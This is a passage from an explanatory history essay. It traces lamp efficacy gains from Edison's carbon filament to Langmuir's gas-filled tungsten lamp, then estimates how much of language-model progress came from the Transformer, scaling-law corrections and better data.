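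But Swan's rod lacked the high resistance that made Edison's lamp economical to supply with current. Swan patented a thread filament in November 1880, but by then Edison's lamp had been in the newspapers for almost a year, so the patent is weak evidence that Swan would have reached a high-resistance filament on his own. The two men independently invented the carbon vacuum lamp, and Edison was first to make one with a filament thin enough for a large parallel system.

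In his reply, Lemley accepts that Edison made an "important but incremental" contribution. That describes the design fairly, since Edison changed one main feature of a lamp whose other parts already existed, but it understates the effect, because the change cut the copper needed for a lighting system by a factor of about 100 compared with one-ohm lamps. Bradley called the high-resistance filament in a vacuum the "grand discovery" of electric lighting. He wrote that he had assumed the discovery was Edison's because Edison held the patent, but that it might turn out to be somebody else's.

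## The tungsten lamp and the industrial laboratory

A lamp's luminous efficacy is the amount of light, in lumens, that it gives for each watt of electric power. The lamps that Edison's company sold in 1881 gave 1.68 lumens per watt. By 1923 a household lamp gave about 10, and the largest lamps gave about 20.

Lamps should be compared on both efficacy and life, because a hotter filament gives more light per watt but fails sooner. Edison decided that a lamp should last 600 hours. As filaments improved, makers ran them hotter and kept the life about the same. Howell and Schroeder (1927), in *History of the Incandescent Lamp*, calculate that the carbon lamp of 1906, which gave 3.4 lumens per watt, would have lasted 139 times as long as the 1881 lamp if both had run at 1.68 lumens per watt. This fits a rule that life is inversely proportional to the seventh power of efficacy, since (3.4 ÷ 1.68)^7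 is 139. By the same rule, getting 10 per cent more light per watt from a given filament roughly halves its life.

### Better carbon

Carbon lamps doubled in efficacy between 1881 and 1906 through many changes in manufacture, and Howell and Schroeder say that nobody can determine how much each one contributed. One change was treating, in which a worker passed current through the filament in gasoline vapour. The vapour broke down on the hot carbon and left a coat of graphite. Thin spots ran hotter and collected more graphite, so the filament became more even. Sawyer and Man had patented the process, and although other makers used it, Edison's lamps did not until the patent expired in 1893.

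The vacuum also became better and cheaper. Emptying a lamp of air took five hours in 1881 and later about 30 minutes. Arturo Malignani, who ran a small electric plant in Udine, in northern Italy, had only a poor mechanical pump. He discovered that phosphorus vapour would remove the last of the gas if the vapour was released while the filament was glowing brightly. General Electric (GE), the successor to Edison's company, bought his American patent and from 1896 could empty a lamp in under two minutes.

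Willis Whitney, the head of GE's research laboratory, made the last large improvement to the carbon filament. He baked filaments in an electric furnace at about 3,500 °C, hoping to drive out traces of ash. The heat unexpectedly turned their graphite coat into a tough, springy shell, which let the filament run hotter. When he tried to repeat the result, he failed because he had ordered uncoated filaments, not realizing that the first batch had been coated. His lamp went on sale in 1905 and gave 25 per cent more light per watt than ordinary carbon lamps.

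### Why tungsten came late

Tungsten is well suited to filaments because it has the highest melting point of any metal, 3,422 °C according to Edison Tech Center's *History of the Incandescent Light*. But its melting point was not common knowledge. Howell and Schroeder report that as late as 1903 one authority put it at 1,500 °C, about 350 degrees cooler than a working carbon filament. According to Bright's *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (1949), some people thought osmium was the hardest metal to melt.

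The melting point is also only a rough guide to how hot a filament can run. Carbon stays solid at higher temperatures than tungsten, but it evaporates well below those temperatures and blackens the bulb. Osmium and tantalum melt at lower temperatures than carbon, yet they evaporate more slowly and make better filaments.

The other difficulty was shaping the metal, since tungsten existed only as a powder or a brittle lump. Alexander Lodygin, whose graphite lamps had lit the dockyard in St Petersburg, spent two years in the 1890s working for Westinghouse on coating carbon or platinum with tungsten and similar metals, without success. When such a filament ran hotter than an ordinary carbon one, the core melted or evaporated through the coating.

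Carl Auer von Welsbach, an Austrian chemist working with osmium, found a way to shape brittle metals. He mixed osmium powder with a binder such as sugar syrup, squeezed the paste through a small hole, burned out the binder and heated the thread until the grains fused. He adapted the method from Swan and other lamp-makers, who had squeezed out cellulose threads in the same way. His lamp gave 5.9 lumens per watt. Osmium was so scarce that the makers wanted burned-out lamps back to recover the metal.

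Werner von Bolton, a chemist at the German company Siemens & Halske, discovered that tantalum was brittle only because it was impure. Pure tantalum could be drawn into wire, and lamps made with it went on sale in 1905. They gave 4.8 lumens per watt and were stronger than osmium lamps. But Bright says they lasted only 200 or 300 hours on alternating current, compared with about 1,000 on direct current.

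Alexander Just and Franz Hanaman, two poorly paid laboratory assistants in Vienna, made a good tungsten filament in 1904. They had begun by coating carbon with tungsten, and like Lodygin they found that the carbon came through the tungsten and blackened the bulb. Some of the blackening came from the carbon paste that held the filament to its wires, and it decreased when they heated the paste in hydrogen. They worked out that their hydrogen was damp and that oxygen from the water was combining with the carbon and carrying it away. They then used damp hydrogen to remove the carbon from the whole filament. They also adapted Welsbach's method to tungsten powder to make what the industry called a pressed filament.

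Just and Hanaman's lamp gave 7.85 lumens per watt, more than twice as much as an ordinary carbon lamp. Others were close behind. Hans Kuzel, also in Vienna, developed a tungsten paste held together only by water, and engineers at Welsbach's company kept adding tungsten to their osmium filaments until no osmium was left. The company's tungsten lamp reached the shops in the summer of 1906, a few months before Just and Hanaman's.

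### Coolidge's wire

Pressed filaments broke easily because they were only grains fused together. A drawn wire would be stronger, and many scientists expected tungsten, like tantalum, to become ductile if purified. William Coolidge of GE's laboratory began testing this in 1906. He made the purest tungsten he could, then added various impurities to see what they did. He concluded that the metal itself was brittle.

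Hot tungsten would bend a little, so Coolidge tried working it hot. In the autumn of 1908 he pulled pressed filaments, a fortieth of an inch thick, through a series of heated dies, each slightly smaller than the last. The tungsten came out flexible even when cold.

Tungsten responds to drawing and heating in the opposite way from what experience with other metals suggested. Drawing copper distorts its crystals and makes it stiff, and heating it lets new crystals form and softens it again. Drawing tungsten stretches its crystals into fibres and makes it flexible, provided it is hot enough to work but too cool for new crystals to form. Heating it beyond that point makes it brittle again.

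Coolidge needed about two more years to make the wire in quantity, starting from bars of pressed powder. The bars cracked under a hammering machine because each blow chilled the spot that the next one hit. He redesigned the hammers so that the blows no longer overlapped. While he was on holiday, his staff prepared 100 bars on his instructions, and all of them broke when he tried to work them. The surface of the fine powder had fused before the oxygen inside could escape, and a coarser powder solved the problem.

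A lucky accident helped with another fault, called offsetting, in which short sections of the glowing wire slid sideways until the wire burned out. A colleague had heated tungsten oxide in a certain type of crucible for a different purpose, and wire made from oxide heated this way did not offset. Coolidge decided that the tungsten had absorbed something from the crucible and began deliberately adding small amounts of other substances.

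GE put drawn-wire lamps on sale in early 1911. It scrapped pressed-filament machinery worth more than half a million dollars and unsold lamps worth nearly as much. The new lamps were cheaper to make and strong enough for cars and trams. The wire was also easy to coil, which soon became important.

### Langmuir's gas-filled lamp

Irving Langmuir, a chemist, joined the laboratory in 1909 and began by studying offsetting, which led him to the gases inside the bulb. Engineers suspected that traces of gas wore the filament away and blackened the glass, so they wanted a better vacuum. Langmuir instead let in small amounts of one gas at a time. Of the likely impurities, only water vapour blackened the bulb. The hot filament splits the water, and the oxygen combines with tungsten to form an oxide that settles on the glass. The hydrogen then recombines with the oxygen, leaving black metal on the glass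 and forming new water that repeats the cycle, so a tiny amount of water can do a lot of damage.

Langmuir next removed almost all the water, even running some lamps in liquid air. The lamps were hardly better than the factory's best. The remaining blackening had to come from evaporation of the tungsten, which a better vacuum could not stop.

Gas at ordinary pressure slows the filament's evaporation, because many of the escaping atoms hit gas molecules and bounce back, but the gas also cools the filament. Langmuir's first test lamp, filled with hydrogen, burned for more than 360 hours without blackening but needed 17 times as much power as a vacuum lamp for the same light. Nitrogen carried away much less heat.

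To find out whether the exchange could ever be worthwhile, Langmuir measured how hot wires lose heat in different gases. He found that a wire behaves as if a layer of still gas about a sixth of an inch thick clings to it, whatever the wire's diameter. The heat crossing this layer is proportional to 1 ÷ ln(D ÷ d), where d is the diameter of the wire and D is the diameter including the layer. A wire 13 thousandths of an inch thick has 12 times the surface of one 1.1 thousandths thick, so at the same temperature it radiates 12 times as much heat, but by this formula it loses only about 1.7 times as much to the gas.

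Langmuir could then estimate how much hotter each filament would have to run in nitrogen to match its efficacy in a vacuum:

| | 25-watt lamp | 1,000-watt lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of wire (thousandths of an inch) | 1.1 | 13 |
| Temperature in a vacuum | 2,050 °C | 2,200 °C |
| Temperature needed in nitrogen | 2,600 °C | 2,300 °C |
| Life in a vacuum at the lower temperature | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
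| Life in a vacuum at the higher temperature | Half an hour | 60 hours |

To break even, the gas would have to make the thin filament last about 2,000 times as long, but the thick one only about 17 times as long. The theory showed that thick filaments had the best chance, but not that a gas-filled lamp would work.

The first thick-filament lamps failed. Tungsten that evaporates in nitrogen should leave a brown deposit on the glass, but Langmuir noticed a black one and again suspected water. He dried the gas more thoroughly, and the lamps worked. But at the usual 110 volts, lamps with filaments this thick would have drawn 2,000 to 6,000 watts, far too much for a house.

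He solved this by winding a thinner wire into a tight coil. One layer of gas surrounds the whole coil, so the coil loses heat like a single thick wire. In late 1913, GE began selling 750- and 1,000-watt lamps of this kind, which had about twice the efficacy of vacuum lamps. Argon conducts heat less well than nitrogen, and using it eventually made 50-watt gas-filled lamps worthwhile.

Edison had tried nitrogen in the early 1880s. He knew it would cool the filament, so he used a thinner one to compensate, but according to Langmuir's theory he should have used a thicker one. His lamp lasted a twentieth as long as a vacuum lamp of the same efficacy. A thicker filament might not have been enough, though, because even after Langmuir's success GE could not make a gas-filled carbon lamp as good as a vacuum one.

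### How much of the gain came after 1880

| Lamp | Date | Lumens per watt | Compared with 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's bamboo filament | 1881 | 1.68 | 1.0 |
| Treated carbon | 1906 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Whitney's carbon | 1905 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Osmium | 1902 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Tantalum | 1905 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Pressed tungsten, 100 watts | 1907 | 7.85 | 4.7 |
| Drawn tungsten in a vacuum, 25 watts | 1927 | 9 | 5.4 |
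| Gas-filled tungsten, 50 watts | 1923 | About 10 | 6 |
| Gas-filled tungsten, 1,000 watts | 1923 | About 20.5 | 12 |

Bright gives slightly lower figures for osmium and Whitney's carbon and a slightly higher one for tantalum. The dates refer to regular sale or to the lamp measured.

Edison's 1881 lamp had 17 per cent of the efficacy of the 50-watt lamp of 1923 and 8 per cent of that of the 1,000-watt lamp, so most of the final efficacy came from later improvements. In household lamps, better carbon filaments doubled efficacy, the change to tungsten multiplied it by another 2.3, and improvements after tungsten multiplied it by 1.3. The little-known improvements to carbon therefore contributed nearly as much as tungsten did. In the largest lamps, the improvements after tungsten multiplied efficacy by 2.6, mostly because the bulbs were filled with gas.

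These figures leave out Edison and Swan's achievement of making a lamp that lasted long enough to be useful. They also leave out the price of electricity, which in the United States fell from about 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in the early 1880s to about 4.5 cents in 1923. Together, the lower price and the better lamp gave a household about 26 times as much light for the same electricity bill.

### Salaried researchers and purchased patents

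GE formed through a merger in 1892. Wise (2024) argues in *The Old GE, 1886-1986* that GE's financiers mainly wanted to stop competition from pushing prices down. Its president, Charles Coffin, had been a shoe merchant and was willing to pay high prices for important patents.

GE opened its research laboratory in 1900 with Whitney and one assistant. According to Bright, no American electrical manufacturer before then had a laboratory capable of real research on incandescent lamps. GE wanted one because Edison's basic patent had expired, German companies were advancing quickly, and George Westinghouse had acquired the American rights to the Nernst lamp. This German design used a glowing rod of metal oxides and needed no vacuum.

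The laboratory gave its researchers salaries, equipment and considerable freedom to choose their problems. Coolidge could spend years on a metal that kept breaking, and Langmuir could study gases before he had any particular lamp in mind. Langmuir started from a fault in GE's own wire, so Science News' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Is Awarded Dr. Langmuir* (1932) is only partly right to describe the gas-filled lamp as a by-product of "pure science". But he did need a general theory of heat loss to see why thick filaments and coils were worth trying. Coolidge had no comparable theory, and the most popular theory, that pure tungsten would be ductile, was wrong.

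GE still depended on outsiders. GE and a partner company paid $250,000 for the American rights to the tantalum lamp, and GE paid $100,000 for the German Welsbach company's American tungsten rights. It also bought the American rights of Just and Hanaman. They had borrowed $60 to apply for their British and French patents, yet Bright considers their filament the most important single advance in the efficiency of incandescent lamps. The laboratory's advantage was greatest afterwards, during the years of expensive work needed to turn a fragile filament into a cheap, strong wire.

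Patents also gave GE and its licensees near-total control of the American market for tungsten lamps. GE's 60-watt lamp cost $1.75 when it appeared in 1907. A year earlier, the German Welsbach company was selling a lamp of similar brightness for 81 cents.

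## How language models were assembled from many contributions

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Popular history does not credit language models to a single inventor, as it credits the steam engine to Watt and the electric lamp to Edison. Their main parts date from 1970 to the 2020s, and some came from people working on unrelated problems, such as rounding errors and file compression.

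The contributions differed greatly in size. By one estimate, the 2017 switch to a design called the Transformer accounts for most of the improvement in training efficiency up to 2023.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

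The calculation runs through a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, which start at random values. During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next in a huge collection of text, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes those tokens more probable.

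Researchers measure the remaining error as loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 1.9 to about 1 in 7. Loss can't reach zero, because even a perfect predictor can't be sure what a writer will write next.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

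### From backpropagation to attention

To adjust a parameter in the right direction, the computer has to determine how a small change in it would affect the loss. Testing a billion parameters one at a time would take a billion runs. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through each step of the calculation and finds the effect of every parameter at once, using about twice as much computation as making the prediction.

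Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method behind backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in a computation. Paul Werbos, in the United States, described a similar method in a 1974 thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences. In the mid-1980s Yann LeCun, David Parker, and a group of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams all arrived at the method for neural networks. The group's 1986 paper made it widely known.

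Early networks for text were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and carried forward a summary of what they had read. They were hard to train with backpropagation because the training signal changed at every step back through the text. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, less than 0.003 per cent of it is left after 100 steps, so the network can't learn that an early word matters to a later one. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis in Munich. In 1997 he and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a solution, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its memory cells hold a value until small control units, called gates, change it. Two or three years later, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the gate that lets a cell forget.

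LSTMs still had to compress everything they had read into a summary of fixed size. This was a serious weakness when translating, because the network read a whole sentence before writing any of the translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at the original sentence while writing, a method they called attention. For each new word, the network scored every word of the original for relevance, turned the scores into weights that added up to 1, and used them to average its representations of the original words. Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism a year earlier to generate handwriting.

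### The Transformer and what followed

In 2017 eight researchers at Google built a translation network without the recurrent part used in earlier ones, relying mainly on attention. Their Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips because they do many calculations in parallel. Most of its other parts were recent, and several came from different areas of research.

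| Part | Who introduced it | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 | Translation with recurrent networks |
| Shortcuts that carry signals past a layer | Kaiming He and colleagues, 2015 | Recognizing images |
| Layer normalization, which keeps signals at a steady size | Jimmy Ba and colleagues, 2016 | Mainly recurrent networks |
| Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters | Diederik Kingma and Ba, 2014 | Training networks of any kind |
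| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | Philip Gage, 1994 | Compressing files |

OpenAI used the Transformer for general next-token prediction in its GPT models from 2018, and made each model much larger than the last. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported in 2017 that loss falls predictably as networks and datasets grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas, known as scaling laws, for how loss depends on parameters, data and compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the balance between parameters and data, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate the correction.

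A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. Training from human feedback makes it more useful. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of this method in 2017, using it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared about 900 pairs of video clips, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-3, and in 2022 reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model.

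Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, published a basic form of the method in 1992. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025. During training, one DeepSeek model's score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

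A point in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* partly explains the 30-year wait. A model has to succeed at some problems before training can reinforce its successes, so the method works poorly, if at all, on small models.

### Who contributed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best available list of contributors. It catalogues 36 innovations used in the main training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers had published detailed accounts.

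| Kind of innovation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | Tensor parallelism |
| Design of the network | 8 | Transformer |
| Cheaper or faster calculation | 7 | FlashAttention |
| Training method | 6 | AdamW, a revision of Adam |
| Data and tokens | 4 | Byte-pair encoding |
| Scaling laws | 2 | Chinchilla |

Companies produced 29 of the 36 and universities produced seven. Twenty-two came from the United States, six from China, three from Britain, and one each from Canada, Germany and Singapore. The other two were joint work, one American and British, the other American and French.

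Llama 3 used 24 of the innovations and DeepSeek-V3 used 17, but they shared only five. Those five are more international than the full list. Two came from American companies, one from a Chinese company, and the other two from British and German universities.

The count depends on what the developers chose to cite. Barnett warns that they tend to cite their own work, and that this probably inflates China's share. DeepSeek produced five of the 17 innovations in its model. Without those five, China would have one innovation out of 31. The list also leaves out human feedback and reasoning, secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly everything before 2017, including backpropagation and the LSTM.

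Many of these innovations took little compute to develop. The published Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight graphics chips. About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. But the amount of compute used has risen quickly. Experiments by Meta's researchers on predicting several tokens at once, published in 2024, took nearly 10,000 times as much as the Transformer experiments. These figures cover only reported experiments and leave out failed attempts.

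Companies published all of this openly enough for rivals to use it, which resembles Cornwall's collective invention, but they also kept a good deal secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Among smaller models, however, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. The best models improved mainly because companies used nearly 5,000 times as much compute on them.

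### An estimate of 22,000

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress: compute, algorithms and data. Researchers compare improvements in algorithms with increases in compute using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method would need to match the newer one. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. Calculating it is like dividing one engine's duty by another's.

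*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate the total gain from better algorithms. It fits a formula relating loss to parameters, data and date, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

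Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and point out that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The nine-year gain is also very sensitive to the rate. Their interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months. At 14 months the gain would be about 200-fold, and at 5 months about 3 million-fold. The conference version of the paper gives a wider interval, 2 to 22 months.

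### Testing the parts

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

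| Newer part | What it does | Gain when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after | Keeps signals at a steady size | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Transforms signals inside a layer | 1.17 |
| Simpler normalization formula | Keeps signals at a steady size | 1.09 |
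| Newer learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the nudges during training | Under 1.05 |

Earlier estimates assumed that efficiency gains from separate improvements multiply, so that a twofold gain and a threefold gain make a sixfold gain. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that combined the older activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the gains.

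They suggest that parts from the same period suit one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from earlier studies for several other innovations they did not test. These give gains of about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives only 76, about 1/290 of 22,000.

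### Why a small gain can become a large one

The missing gain could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. They assumed that loss has a floor of 1.9, and fitted a curve to the part above it, where C is training compute:

- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

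The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. To halve its loss above the floor, a Transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute, while an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

| Loss above the floor | Compute, Transformer | Compute, LSTM | Transformer's gain |
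|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 210 |
| 1.0 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 1,100 |

These gains were calculated from the rounded exponents, so they differ slightly from the 7.9 and 29 that Gundlach and colleagues give for the first two rows. The last two rows are far beyond anything they tested.

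This is probably because small models make most of their mistakes on short-range patterns, such as which word tends to follow "of the". An LSTM can learn these almost as well as a Transformer. A larger model has already learned them, so further improvement depends more on using words that came much earlier. In 2020, Kaplan's team found that LSTMs matched Transformers on the early tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

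The other innovation whose value grew with scale was the Chinchilla correction. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team recommended about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20. Kaplan's recipe came from fairly small models, where the two recommendations nearly agree. The gain from correcting it, calculated with the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, is only about 1.2 times at 10^20 operations, but 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 times at 10^23.

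### Adding up to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360-fold. Because the individual gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which add.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
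| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the gain. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, which is the product of a borrowed estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs and only about 1.3 for all the tested improvements to the Transformer since 2017.

Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about 20 per cent of the total. They modelled it as reducing loss by a fixed percentage and attributed any further improvement over time to general progress. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and companies use more compute every year, this method wrongly attributes that growth to new inventions.

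For the same reason, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose companies keep building the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with increasing compute, and nobody invents anything. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays twofold, which means zero progress. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects the absence of new inventions.

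The gain also depends on how much compute a developer has. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in computer hardware over a decade. A university group with a few chips would have gained far less from the same published papers than a large company did.

### How reliable the estimate is

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. At 40 tokens of text per parameter, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM's curve more than 100,000-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the growth in the gain might change at larger scales.

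The two exponents differ by 0.026. If that difference were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10^16 operations. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, compared with 3,360 now. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across this range, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

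The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid some of the Transformer's advantage with long texts.

The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but the size of this gap is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000 to 2012–2023, but Ho's team calculated it from 2014. Halving every eight months from 2012 would give more than 90,000. The borrowed figure of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs may also be too low, since Forethought cites later studies that found gains of 7 and 20, growing with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800. The 22,000 may also be too high, because Ho accepts that his team wrongly treated all laboratories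 as equally efficient at any given date, which could have made progress look much faster than it was.

None of these estimates covers everything that matters in a language model. Thirteen of Barnett's 36 innovations produce mathematically the same result faster or on more chips, so their compute-equivalent gain is 1, although nobody could train a large model without some of them. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considers methods for handling long documents very important but can't quantify them. The estimates also leave out human feedback and reasoning.

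### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so they could not detect gains from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that these gains accounted for most of the progress. Developers once trained models on almost raw web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, pay experts to write material, and use existing models to generate more.

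Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested part of this claim. They chose one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of these designs and datasets, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

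At 10^19 operations, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer design a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the total. Here too the gains did not fully multiply. Their product is 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

This result conflicts less with that of Gundlach and colleagues than it seems to. They found that 88 per cent of the gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance of parameters and data. Patel and Han's comparison leaves out both, because they started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and used the best balance for every design. Both studies found that later design changes saved little compute in small models.

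Data may matter less at larger scales. A small model has room for only the most useful text, while a large one can absorb poor text without much harm and soon runs short of good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that with enough compute, the best filter is no filter. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of datasets changes with scale. Design changes may matter more at larger scales. Patel and Han think these changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't show.

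Byrnes roughly estimates what made it cheaper to match GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by early 2026 a program called nanochat could match it for $73, about 600 times less. He guesses that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8, cheaper hardware by 6, better learning methods by 5 and faster implementation by 2.5, though he admits he did not check these figures in detail. By these figures, none of the four accounts for more than a third of the saving, measured on a logarithmic scale.

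## What the cases share, and whether the inventions were inevitable

This table compares the main steps in steam and lighting with the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

| Invention | Inherited | New | Gain | Years since last big step | Close rivals | How knowledge spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savery's pump, 1698 | Steam pushing water up; cooling drawing it up | Steam for both, with cold water to speed the cycle | Unknown | 45, since François's water-raiser | None known | Patent, demonstrations, a sales book |
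| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Papin's cylinder, a boiler, a beam | Injected water, self-acting valves | First to drain deep mines | 22, since Papin's cylinder | None known | Licences under Savery's patent |
| Watt's condenser, 1765 | Newcomen's engine | A separate cold vessel | 1.9 times Smeaton's best duty | 53, since Newcomen | Disputed | Patent and royalties |
| Cornish engine, 1812–1840s | Condenser, Watt's trials of expansion | High-pressure steam cut off early, many small changes | 3 to 4 times Watt's best duty | 47, since the condenser | Trevithick and Woolf | Monthly reports, visits |
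| Carbon lamp, 1879 | Carbon burner, mercury pump, dynamo | Thread-thin carbon in a high vacuum | About 100 times less copper than one-ohm lamps | 14, since Sprengel's pump | Several | Patents, lectures, newspapers |
| Tungsten lamp, 1904–13 | Carbon lamp, Welsbach's paste method | Tungsten filament, flexible wire, gas filling | 2.3 times the light per watt, later up to 6 | 25, since the carbon lamp | Several | Patents that companies bought and licensed |
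| Transformer, 2017 | Attention and other recent parts | Translation without a recurrent network | About 8 times less compute in small models, perhaps 350 in large ones | 3, since attention | Similar aim, different design | Open papers, then more secrecy |

The size of the gains depends on the baseline. National MagLab's *Steam Condensing Engine 1769* puts the fuel consumption of Watt's engine at 25 to 30 per cent of a Newcomen engine's, which makes Watt's 3.3 to 4 times as efficient. Ferguson calls it twice as efficient as the best Newcomen engine. These figures can both be right, because Watt's first pumping engines needed 31 per cent as much coal as the average engine Smeaton measured in 1769, but 53 per cent as much as Smeaton's own.

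### Common patterns and their exceptions

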